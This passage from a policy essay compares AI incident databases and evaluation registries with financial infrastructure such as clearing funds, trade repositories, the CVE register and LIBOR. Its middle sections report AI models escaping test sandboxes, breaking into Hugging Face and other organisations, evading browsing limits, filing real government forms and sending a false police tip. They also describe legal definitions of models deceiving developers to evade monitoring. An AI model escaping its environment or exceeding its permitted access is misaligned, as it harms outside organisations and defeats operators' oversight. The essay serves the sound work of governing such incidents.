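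Developers do share one kind of loss, because a serious accident at one company could lead to public anger and strict laws that affect them all. That risk may motivate them to prevent disasters, but it also gives them a reason to hide smaller failures. A clearing house member can't hide a missed margin payment, but an AI company can conceal an incident, and that shared loss doesn't occur until somebody discovers it.

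A deposit could give developers a reason to report failures. Each developer would put money in an account and forfeit some of it if an auditor found an incident it had failed to report. Suppose reporting a failure would cost a developer $1 million in lost sales, and it has a 10% chance of being caught if it stays silent. The penalty would have to exceed $10 million to make silence more expensive than reporting, on average. If whistleblowers and inspections raised the chance to 50%, the penalty would only have to exceed $2 million. The scheme would need a clear definition of a reportable incident, someone with access to look for violations, and a judge who doesn't work for the members. A smaller developer might also be unable to lock up $10 million, so better detection is a fairer deterrent than a bigger deposit.

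A rule that made all the developers forfeit money when one concealed an incident would more closely resemble a default fund. It would give each developer a reason to urge the others to report, but they might all prefer a weak inspector, because each would lose money whenever an inspector found a concealed incident.

An insurer that pays for harm from AI models would want to know about failures, and could charge less to developers that report them promptly. It would need enough data on past harm to set a price, and an incomplete incident database is a poor source. It would also have to avoid raising premiums when developers report near misses, since that would give them another reason to keep quiet. It could instead refuse to pay for a failure that the developer had seen before and hadn't reported.

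Legal liability could do more than voluntary deposits, because it also applies to developers that would never volunteer to pay one. A clinic that bought a medical note-taking tool relying on a false registry entry might sue whoever submitted the entry. The clinic would have to show that an accurate entry would have changed its decision, which is difficult if it also relied on a sales pitch and a trial of the tool. Making the registry's operator liable for every mistake would be dangerous, since one lawsuit could bankrupt a small non-profit. A law could protect an operator that followed its published checks and hold the submitter responsible for false statements.

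Outside finance, the nearest model to a default fund is American nuclear insurance. If damage from a reactor accident exceeds the plant's own $500 million of cover, the owners of every large US reactor must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor, so they have a financial interest in one another's safety. If AI developers similarly had to share the cost of a major accident, an unreported near miss at developer B could lead to an accident that developer A helps pay for, and A would have a reason to want a full database. This would require a law defining which accidents count, and enough solvent developers to share the cost, because with only a few, one accident might ruin several of them.

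An operator could also expel a developer that conceals incidents. The strength of this threat depends on how much the developer values access, and anyone can read the public part of an incident database. Losing the restricted warnings might hurt the developer, but expelling it would also end its reports. The threat would be much stronger in a model identity system, since websites might turn away the expelled developer's agents.

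### Running costs and what payers can demand

Suppose an incident database costs $1.8 million a year to run. If Developers A to E from the earlier example pay equal flat fees, each owes $360,000. This gives them equal leverage but is hardest on the smallest. If they pay by the number of reports they file, A owes $720,000 and E owes $90,000. This penalizes honest reporting, although it looks fairer. With 900 reports a year, each report costs $2,000, which a developer can save by not filing it.

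The operator could instead charge heavy users of the data, such as insurers that download the whole database every day. It would have to exempt independent researchers, who could rarely afford the fee.

| Source of money | Who gains leverage | Main problem for an incident database |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fees | Every member, equally | Small developers may be unable to pay |
| Fees per report | Developers that file the most | Developers save money by reporting less |
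| Fees for heavy readers | The largest readers | They may want exclusive data |
| Compulsory levy | Lawmakers or the agency that approves the budget | It needs a law |
| Grants | The main donors | Donors may move on to newer projects |
| Public contract | The agency that signs it | One missed renewal can stop the service |

A compulsory levy takes leverage away from individual payers. For instance, a 0.01% levy on developers' combined revenue of $18 billion would raise the full $1.8 million, and A couldn't withhold its share in protest at an embarrassing report. American companies already pay such a levy to the board that oversees their auditors. But the SEC approves that board's budget, so the companies can still lobby the SEC.

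A database that relies on voluntary fees can limit its dependence on any one payer by capping each payer's share and requiring a year's notice before a payer leaves. It can also draw on several funding sources, or fund different tasks from different sources, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose for standards and testing tools. Developers that hire their own auditors have the same kind of leverage as the database's payers, since an auditor that expects to be rehired may go easy on them.

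### The CVE register's missed renewal

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, a public register of software flaws, came within hours of losing its only government contract. It gives each known flaw a number, so that a software company and its customers know they are discussing the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the register under contract to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Security teams around the world use the numbers for free.

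On Tuesday 15 April 2025, MITRE confirmed that its funding to run CVE would lapse the next day. After a day of alarm in the industry, CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The Record reported that the contract was worth $57.8 million and the extension ran for 11 months, until 16 March 2026.

Yosry Barsoum, a vice president at MITRE, said that CISA had "identified incremental funding", but CISA's Matt Hartman said that "there was no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue". In either case, the register's users around the world depended on how one agency handled the contract.

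The scare also produced competitors. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reported that people were already setting up organisations to replace the system. One was the CVE Foundation, a non-profit started by members of the programme's board to end CVE's dependence on one government. A commentator on Energy Central later wrote that the foundation had lined up more than enough money to take over, but that CISA was campaigning hard to keep the contract. If that is right, CISA valued the control that came with paying, even while it was cutting costs elsewhere.

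CVE's board heard on 21 January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to minutes that CSO (2026) quotes. CISA and MITRE then renegotiated the contract to remove the looming expiry date. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, cites sources who said the programme appeared to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. That makes another accidental lapse less likely, but CISA is still the programme's sponsor.

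In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a plan for Congress to write CISA's role in the programme into law through the annual defence bill. By August, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described officials' warnings that rigid rules could limit the programme's ability to adapt. A law would make the programme harder to abandon, but it would also make it more difficult to replace CISA as sponsor.

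Secure funding hasn't settled doubts about quality. In September CISA published a plan to improve CVE's data as the number of recorded flaws surged. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts were sceptical, partly because the plan didn't address problems with software identifiers and CISA hadn't released the baseline figures needed to measure progress. In November, O'Flaherty (2026) reported in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* that CISA had also introduced a new framework for the programme.

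### Principle 15 and a six-month reserve

Principle 15 of the PFMI deals with losses unrelated to a member's default, such as those from a lawsuit, a failed project or the departure of a major customer. An FMI must hold enough of its own cash, or assets it can quickly sell, to keep running through such losses or to close in an orderly way. It needs a plan for recovery or closure and must hold enough to carry out that plan or to cover six months of operating expenses, whichever is greater. Money set aside for a member's default doesn't count toward this amount. The FMI also needs a plan for raising more capital if its reserve runs low.

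The $1.8 million database could apply the same rule. Suppose it spends $1.2 million on eight staff, $250,000 on hosting and security, $200,000 on lawyers and insurance, and $150,000 on its office and audit. Six months of expenses would be $900,000.

It then has to estimate the cost of closing. It might run normally for three months while it looks for a new host, at a cost of $450,000, and then spend $225,000 over three more months transferring the records. Redundancy pay and legal work add $325,000, so it needs a reserve of $1 million.

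The database has $1.3 million in the bank, but $300,000 of that is a donation restricted to translating reports, and another $200,000 is owed to suppliers. That leaves $800,000 available, which is $200,000 short of the $1 million it needs. A developer's promise to help in an emergency doesn't fill the gap, because that developer leaving might be what causes the emergency. Adding 10% to everyone's fees would raise $180,000 a year and close the gap in a little over 13 months.

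The plan also has to cover what happens to the records. Other organisations can keep copies of the public entries, but the operator must transfer restricted details securely or destroy them. A model identity system would need longer to close, since websites might start rejecting legitimate agents as soon as it stopped confirming their credentials.

A six-month reserve would have let CVE operate until about October 2025 without a new contract, long enough to negotiate with another sponsor. Such a reserve would also help the incident database resist pressure from Developer A. If A stopped paying its $720,000 a year over a report it disliked, $1 million would cover the missing fees for more than 16 months. But this would use up money the database needs for an orderly closure, so it would have to start looking for replacement funding at once.

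## Incident databases: getting firms to report against their own interest

Even a well-funded incident database is of little use if developers don't report their failures to it. Financial regulators had a similar problem with private derivatives contracts. After the 2008 financial crisis, they required firms to report these contracts to trade repositories, but the first reports were so inconsistent that supervisors struggled to add them up.

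### What trade repositories collect

When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, some traders feared that the sellers of credit default swaps on its debt would owe as much as $400 billion. DTCC's register of these contracts showed $72 billion outstanding. After netting, only $5.2 billion changed hands. Supervisors had no comparable register for most other derivatives, so they couldn't check rumours about them.

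A report to a trade repository identifies both parties and gives the type of contract, its size, price, dates, collateral and current value. Firms must also report later changes. In the United States only one party, usually the dealer, reports. In the EU both parties have had to report since February 2014, by the end of the next working day.

Double reporting lets repositories check one party's account against the other's. Suppose a bank and a dealer agree a €100 million swap and report it to different repositories. The repositories first pair the two reports, using a trade number that both should contain, and then compare the terms. In the early years each party often made up its own number, so the pairing failed. A supervisor who added the two registers together would count two swaps worth €200 million in total. Deleting every unpaired report would remove the swap from the data. Repositories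 also accepted different formats for the same item, so even reports with matching numbers could appear to disagree about a date or a currency.

In 2013 Scott O'Malia, a commissioner at the US derivatives regulator, complained that his staff couldn't find the "London Whale" in their data. This was a highly conspicuous derivatives position at JPMorgan that had lost more than $6 billion the year before.

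The European data was still poor seven years after reporting began. In 2021 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) found that firms reported about 7% of derivatives late, and that repositories could not pair about 47% of open contracts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Merrill Lynch £34.5 million in 2017 for failing to report 68.5 million trades over two years, or about 50p a trade. ESMA also fined DTCC's European repository €64,000 in 2016 because supervisors had waited up to 62 days for data they were entitled to see immediately.

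CPMI and IOSCO, the committees behind the PFMI, published common standards in 2017 and 2018. Both parties to a contract now use a single trade number, and a fixed order of priority determines who creates it (for example, the clearing house if one is involved). Another code identifies the type of contract, and the Legal Entity Identifier identifies each party. In April 2024 the EU moved every firm to one file format and raised data fields from 129 to 203. A repository can now automatically pair the bank's report with the dealer's and detect if one is missing, but it still can't detect a contract that neither party reports.

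### Databases built from news reports

The two best-known AI incident databases rely mostly on failures that reached the news, because a developer may hold the only record of its own failure.

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches reputable news media. Its definition covers only harm that has happened, including injuries, disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions and finds no agreement on whether a near miss counts, and no rule for when an incident begins and ends. If a medical note-taking tool makes the same error in 500 patients'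 files, one database could record one incident and another 500.

The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, with about 5,300 reports on them. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much these records reveal about risk. They chose self-driving cars because California requires every company testing them on public roads to report its collisions and miles driven, which gives a crash rate to compare with news coverage.

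From July 2014 to February 2025, the database recorded 75 self-driving incidents. It had none in 57% of the months, and reports arrived an average of 170 days after the event. Abraham and colleagues adjusted for these delays, media attention and the growth in miles driven. They concluded that statistical models of this kind were inadequate on their own for judging risk, but useful to a panel of experts. Sean McGregor, who co-wrote the paper, created the database, which makes the finding more persuasive.

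Readers don't always notice such limits. In early 2026 a post on the database's blog said deepfake fraud was now a default business model. Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

News stories also rarely explain why an agent failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of the tools the agent could use. The logs include the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. If an agent emails a customer's file to a stranger, its chain of thought might show that it obeyed an instruction hidden on a web page, or that it misread its user's request. These faults need different fixes. Developers seldom volunteer this material, because it can expose trade secrets and users'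 private data.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, was the first US state law to require reports from developers of the most advanced models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
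2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A California Assembly analysis of the bill describes such risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This excludes tests designed to provoke such deception.

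Only the fourth can apply before anyone is harmed. New York and Illinois have copied the definition almost unchanged in laws that take effect at the start of 2027, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

| Rules | What developers report | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only some cases of deception |
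| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Only some cases of deception |
| EU, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | No |
| US federal practices | Control incidents and near misses | None, as the practices are voluntary | Yes |

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. For AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring, the Act sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days.

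*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The document comes from three US federal agencies: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the cybersecurity agency that pays for the CVE register. Three of the ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public.

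Under these practices, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's ability to oversee it. The actions can qualify even if they harm nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but posed "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

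Suppose a developer tells an agent to test software on an isolated computer. If the agent gets onto the internet, that is a control incident, even if it does nothing there. If it finds an unblocked route to the internet but a monitor stops it before it gets online, that is a near miss. California's law probably wouldn't require the developer to report either.

The agencies' definition fits what developers observe much better than the state laws do. But a developer can still decide for itself whether an action was "significant", and the agencies have left a common severity scale for future work.

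### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. It had already reported the attack to the local police without knowing who was responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack.

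The public therefore learned of the attack from the victim, and for five days Hugging Face's announcement had no matching report from OpenAI. OpenAI later voluntarily published a technical report and let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate.

California officials said the breach didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's wording supports them on three of the four definitions, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. The fourth is less clear. The models got past OpenAI's controls, but that definition also requires deception of the developer and a material increase in catastrophic risk. A developer's lawyers could easily argue that a breach with limited consequences showed neither.

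State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether the law obliged OpenAI to report at all, because the breach arguably fits none of the Act's categories of serious incident. European Commission guidance says that cybersecurity breaches count, but it isn't binding. The AI Office was still much better placed than California, because it had received a report and could demand more detail.

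### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests without anyone noticing at the time.

The search covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found another set with internet access that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan picked out 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed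 them. This found no further incidents of similar severity.

Anthropic looked hard and published what it found, including its own mistake. But the first search covered only 0.03% of the transcripts in the second, and Anthropic found the fourth incident because it was preparing records for an outsider. Anthropic also relied on its own model to review transcripts of that model's behaviour. An outside investigator who chose which records to examine and which tools to use would provide a better check.

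On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

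In one case, Claude was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, Claude found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

In another case, Claude sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The tip went to a spam folder (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*). Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*), 81 days after Claude sent the tip, and the police criticised the delay.

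Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the tip and then a week or two to report it. A legal deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident limits only the second delay. If SB 53 had covered the tip, Anthropic might well have met the law's 15-day deadline, and a developer that never checked its logs would never have had to report anything. To limit the first delay, the law would need to require monitoring as well as prompt reports.

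Other developers were slow to disclose incidents they knew about. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

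### GovAI's seven recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers. The 2026 incidents show why each recommendation might be useful.

| Recommendation | Relevant experience in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make reports of near misses compulsory | State laws cover almost none of them |
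| Include incidents in training, testing and internal use | OpenAI's and Anthropic's breaches all happened during tests |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | METR's investigation needed OpenAI's consent |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent acted | Hugging Face called the police without knowing who had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts only because it still had them |
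| Test safe harbours for early and candid reports | OpenAI disclosed the breach and later faced a lawsuit |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | The EU doesn't require developers to share lessons routinely |

The first recommendation is the most contested. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) would keep near misses in voluntary channels and out of formal reporting. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, but there is a practical argument for this position. Developers run a huge number of tests, and agents probably try things they shouldn't every day. If each attempt required a legal report, the agency would receive more than it could handle, and developers might test less to avoid the paperwork.

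Voluntary channels have the opposite problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the Forum's members were using their information-sharing agreement. A middle course would require a report only when an agent got past at least one control and something else stopped it. Developers could count the rest and report a total each quarter.

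### Candour and liability

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this is also the information a plaintiff or prosecutor would most want.

OpenAI's experience shows the risk. California's attorney general subpoenaed the company (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). In November he sued it, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the breach (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Another developer might decide to disclose less. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public, but a firm is much more tempted to stay silent when no outsider has noticed.

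Confidential reporting is one answer, and aviation has the best-known example. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter and keeps no copy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, waives fines for inadvertent violations they report within ten days. The protection excludes crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders, according to *what the evidence list actually defines*, a newsletter from the technology company TinyFish.

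AI has too few leading developers for this to work as well. A report about "an agent that broke into a platform for sharing models" would have identified OpenAI to anyone who read the news in July. Confidentiality can also keep information from the people affected. The Philadelphia police needed to know who had sent the tip, and an anonymous statistic published a year later would not have helped them.

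A safe harbour protects a company from some of the legal consequences of reporting a failure. In the earlier example of a developer with a 10% chance of being caught, reporting a failure cost $1 million, so the penalty for hiding it had to exceed $10 million. If a safe harbour reduced the cost of reporting to $200,000, the penalty would only have to exceed $2 million. Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% would have the same effect, but a safe harbour may be easier to achieve.

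A safe harbour can reward carelessness. A developer could neglect its safeguards, report the resulting breach within the deadline and leave the victim without compensation. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by protecting the report and not the underlying conduct. A court couldn't use the report as evidence, but the victim could still sue and demand the original logs. The state could waive its fine for late discovery and keep its power to punish recklessness. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the US think tank IAPS, proposes combining a safe harbour with penalties for false or negligent reports, and independent auditors to help detect them.

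Mandatory publication gives victims, customers and researchers the most information, but it also exposes unfixed flaws to attackers. A company that knows its report will appear online may let its lawyers write it, so investigators learn less. Merrill Lynch's failure to report 68.5 million trades suggests that penalties must also be large enough to make firms report.

SAFE, a scheme that an alliance proposed weeks after the Hugging Face breach, would combine confidential reporting with publication. A developer would notify the affected organisation immediately, its exposed customers within 72 hours and the alliance, confidentially, within four business days. It would publish preliminary findings after 30 days. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* objects that the proposal has no safe harbour and no independent body to hold the data. The lack of an independent body is more serious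 for a shared database, because members would be sending reports of their own incidents to one another.

No single method suits every event. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, argue for combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. A sensible combination would require firms to report both incidents that affect outsiders and serious near misses. Reports of incidents affecting outsiders would eventually be published, while near-miss reports would be protected. Staff and users could report anything else voluntarily.

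### Who decides what counts

Developers shouldn't set the reporting threshold, because each of them has less to report if it is high. But they know which events are informative, so a regulator should consult them and publish their advice. SB 53 sets the threshold in the statute, which protects it from quiet changes but means only the legislature can correct a mistake. The Office of Emergency Services can also accept federal rules or guidance in place of the state's if they are equivalent or stricter, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. A better arrangement would put minimum duties in the statute and let the regulator add new kinds of incident, but require it to get legislative approval before removing any.

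*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, supports the law's approach of letting companies design their own risk practices while the state verifies their claims. It also recommends that California ensure developers report enough about serious incidents. The field is small, and the report's contributors now work on different sides of it. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. A regulator would struggle to avoid hiring such people, but it could keep them out of decisions about their recent employers.

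If a private body such as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI ran the database, its public directors should have a separate vote on any proposal to raise the threshold.

### Who can edit or delay an entry

A developer should be able to ask for errors in an entry about its model to be corrected, and for publication to be delayed while someone fixes a dangerous flaw. Staff with no ties to any developer should decide whether to grant these requests. If they grant a delay, the operator could immediately publish a numbered placeholder with the date of the incident and the reason for the delay, then release the full entry after 90 days unless the regulator approved an extension. Corrections should appear beside the original text, since replacing it would let a developer gradually rewrite the record of its incidents.

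SB 53 provides much less than this. The state's reports to the governor and legislature must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The incident reports are exempt from public-records law, and the state publishes only an annual anonymised summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Readers of that summary may be unable to tell whether one developer caused most of the incidents.

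### Who sees the raw report

| Reader | Developer's name | What failed and how to prevent it | Working attack methods | Full logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator and its investigators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affected organisation | Yes | Yes | What it needs to secure its systems | The parts that concern it |
| Other developers | Not for near misses | Yes | Warning signs only | No |
| Public | Not for near misses | Yes, after any delay | No | No |

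Withholding the developer's name after a near miss reduces accountability somewhat but brings in more reports. The regulator would still know the name and could publish it if the developer repeated the failure. Investigators should record each time anyone opens the logs, because the logs contain users' data and may interest foreign governments.

The database also needs a rule for which reports contractors can see. The same outside company built the tests in which all four Claude breaches occurred. If that company could see only its own clients' reports, it might not learn that its environments had failed elsewhere, but access to every report would give it valuable information about its customers. The database's staff could instead send it the reports that concern its own products.

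### How to detect a developer's influence

The operator should log every request to change, delay or remove an entry and publish the totals by developer. Suppose Developer A gets 18 of the 20 delays it requests in a year (90%), while the other developers together get 14 of 40 (35%). Developer A may have had more flaws that were dangerous to publish, but an auditor should read the files to find out.

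Such a log can't reveal incidents that A never reported. One way to estimate these is the method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Here the first catch is A's own reports, and the second is reports about A's models from users, victims and outside testers. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of all incidents:

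estimated incidents = (reported by A × reported by outsiders) ÷ reported by both

If A reported 40 incidents, outsiders reported 30, and 12 appear in both groups, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100, so A has reported about 40% of its incidents. This estimate is reliable only if A is no more likely to report an incident when outsiders know about it. A real developer probably is more likely to, which increases the overlap and makes A's reporting look more complete than it is. If the overlap were 20, the estimate would fall to 60. The estimate also leaves out failures that outsiders had no chance to see, such as those inside A's test environments.

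For these, an auditor has to examine A's logs. Suppose the logs contain 100 reportable incidents and A has hidden 20 of them. If the auditor independently identified ten of the 100 at random and checked whether A had reported each one, it would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one hidden incident. The auditor should also choose which logs to search, since Anthropic's first search left out the transcripts that contained its fourth breach.

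Both methods need people outside the developer to notice and report failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. Outside reports matter even more for open-weight models, because the developer can't observe them once other people run them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore argues that reporting duties should cover companies throughout the supply chain. It also warns that New York's law gives some parties reasons to avoid reporting, and recommends making reports easier to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

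On 28 October 2026, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested a voluntary pilot to collect such reports across borders. Governments, businesses and other users would report serious AI failures and near misses, including those below existing legal thresholds. Participants would first agree on categories and on what to record, then test secure ways to exchange reports, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Agreeing on categories first could save them some of the years that derivatives regulators spent reconciling incompatible reports. The pilot could also supply the second account that most AI incidents lack, especially if all reports of the same incident carried the same number. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting where Wong raised the idea, promised expert talks on AI safety but set no timetable and did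 not commit to the pilot.

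## Evaluation registries: recording results submitted by interested parties

Developers often prefer to keep their failures out of an incident database, but they are usually glad to submit good test scores to an evaluation registry, and the danger is that they will submit only the good ones. LIBOR, the London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, which finance relied on for decades, had a similar weakness because it was based on estimates from banks that gained or lost money depending on the result.

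### How banks set LIBOR

LIBOR was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. It consisted of 150 rates, one for each combination of ten currencies and 15 loan periods, from overnight to a year. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) estimated that contracts worth at least $300 trillion used these rates. A company with a loan at "LIBOR plus 2%", for example, paid more interest when LIBOR rose. A change of 0.01 percentage points in every rate would have moved about $30 billion a year from one side of these contracts to the other.

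Each working day, a panel of banks for each currency submitted the rates at which they thought they could borrow. The panels ranged from 18 banks for the dollar to six for the Danish krone, and Barclays sat on all ten panels, according to *The LIBOR Scandal* (2013). Many banks hadn't borrowed for the period in question, so they had to estimate. A contractor, Thomson Reuters, discarded roughly the highest and lowest quarters of the submissions and averaged the rest.

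On a panel of eight banks, that means dropping the top two and bottom two figures:

| | Submissions in order (%) | Figures averaged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight banks are honest | 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03, 2.04, 2.05, 2.06, 2.07 | 2.02 to 2.05 | 2.035% |
| One bank changes 2.05 to 1.95 | 1.95, 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03, 2.04, 2.06, 2.07 | 2.01 to 2.04 | 2.025% |
| Another bank also changes 2.04 to 1.95 | 1.95, 1.95, 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03, 2.06, 2.07 | 2.00 to 2.03 | 2.015% |

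The calculation throws out the false 1.95, but the rate still falls, because an honest 2.01 replaces the missing 2.05 in the average. If the dishonest bank owed three months' interest at LIBOR on $10 billion, the fall of 0.01 percentage points would save it $250,000. Trimming limits the damage, because the bank would gain nothing more by submitting 1% and would need an accomplice to move the rate further.

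### Why banks submitted false figures

According to HM Treasury, banks had two motives for misreporting their LIBOR submissions. Their traders held contracts whose value depended on LIBOR, so they wanted it higher on some days and lower on others. Banks also wanted to protect their reputations, which always gave them a reason to submit lower figures. LIBOR's administrator published each bank's figure every day, and during the financial crisis a high figure suggested that other banks considered that bank a risky borrower.

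The British Bankers' Association (BBA), the banks' own trade association, administered LIBOR through a subsidiary, and a committee of market participants was responsible for overseeing it. The public didn't know who sat on the committee, but the banks that supplied the figures were heavily involved in policing them. Nobody routinely compared submissions with actual loans. Submitting to LIBOR wasn't a regulated activity in the UK, so the financial regulator had to base its cases on the banks' other business.

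In June 2012 the regulator fined Barclays £59.5 million, after a 30% discount for settling early, and US authorities fined it $360 million. Barclays' LIBOR submitters had taken requests from its traders, and managers had told them to lower their figures to avoid bad press. Staff raised concerns about LIBOR with the bank's compliance department three times, and each time it failed to deal with them properly. UBS paid about $1.5 billion later that year, and Deutsche Bank about $2.5 billion in 2015.

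### The repairs

The government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior regulator, to review LIBOR. He recommended keeping it, because replacing a rate used in so many contracts could have caused instability and years of litigation. The government accepted all ten points of his plan. A new administrator would replace the BBA, and both running LIBOR and submitting rates to it would become regulated activities. Banks would have to support their figures with transaction data, keep records and have regular outside audits. The administrator would drop the currencies and loan periods with too little trading behind them. It would also wait three months before publishing each bank's figures, so that a bank in trouble would have less reason to hide it.

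IOSCO, which helped to write the PFMI, turned similar ideas into 19 principles for financial benchmarks in July 2013. The principles make the administrator responsible for every stage of a benchmark, including any it contracts out. It must manage conflicts of interest, anchor the benchmark in observable transactions between independent parties, and explain publicly how far each figure depends on judgement. Submitters need a code of conduct. The administrator also has to handle complaints, keep an audit trail for five years and commission outside audits.

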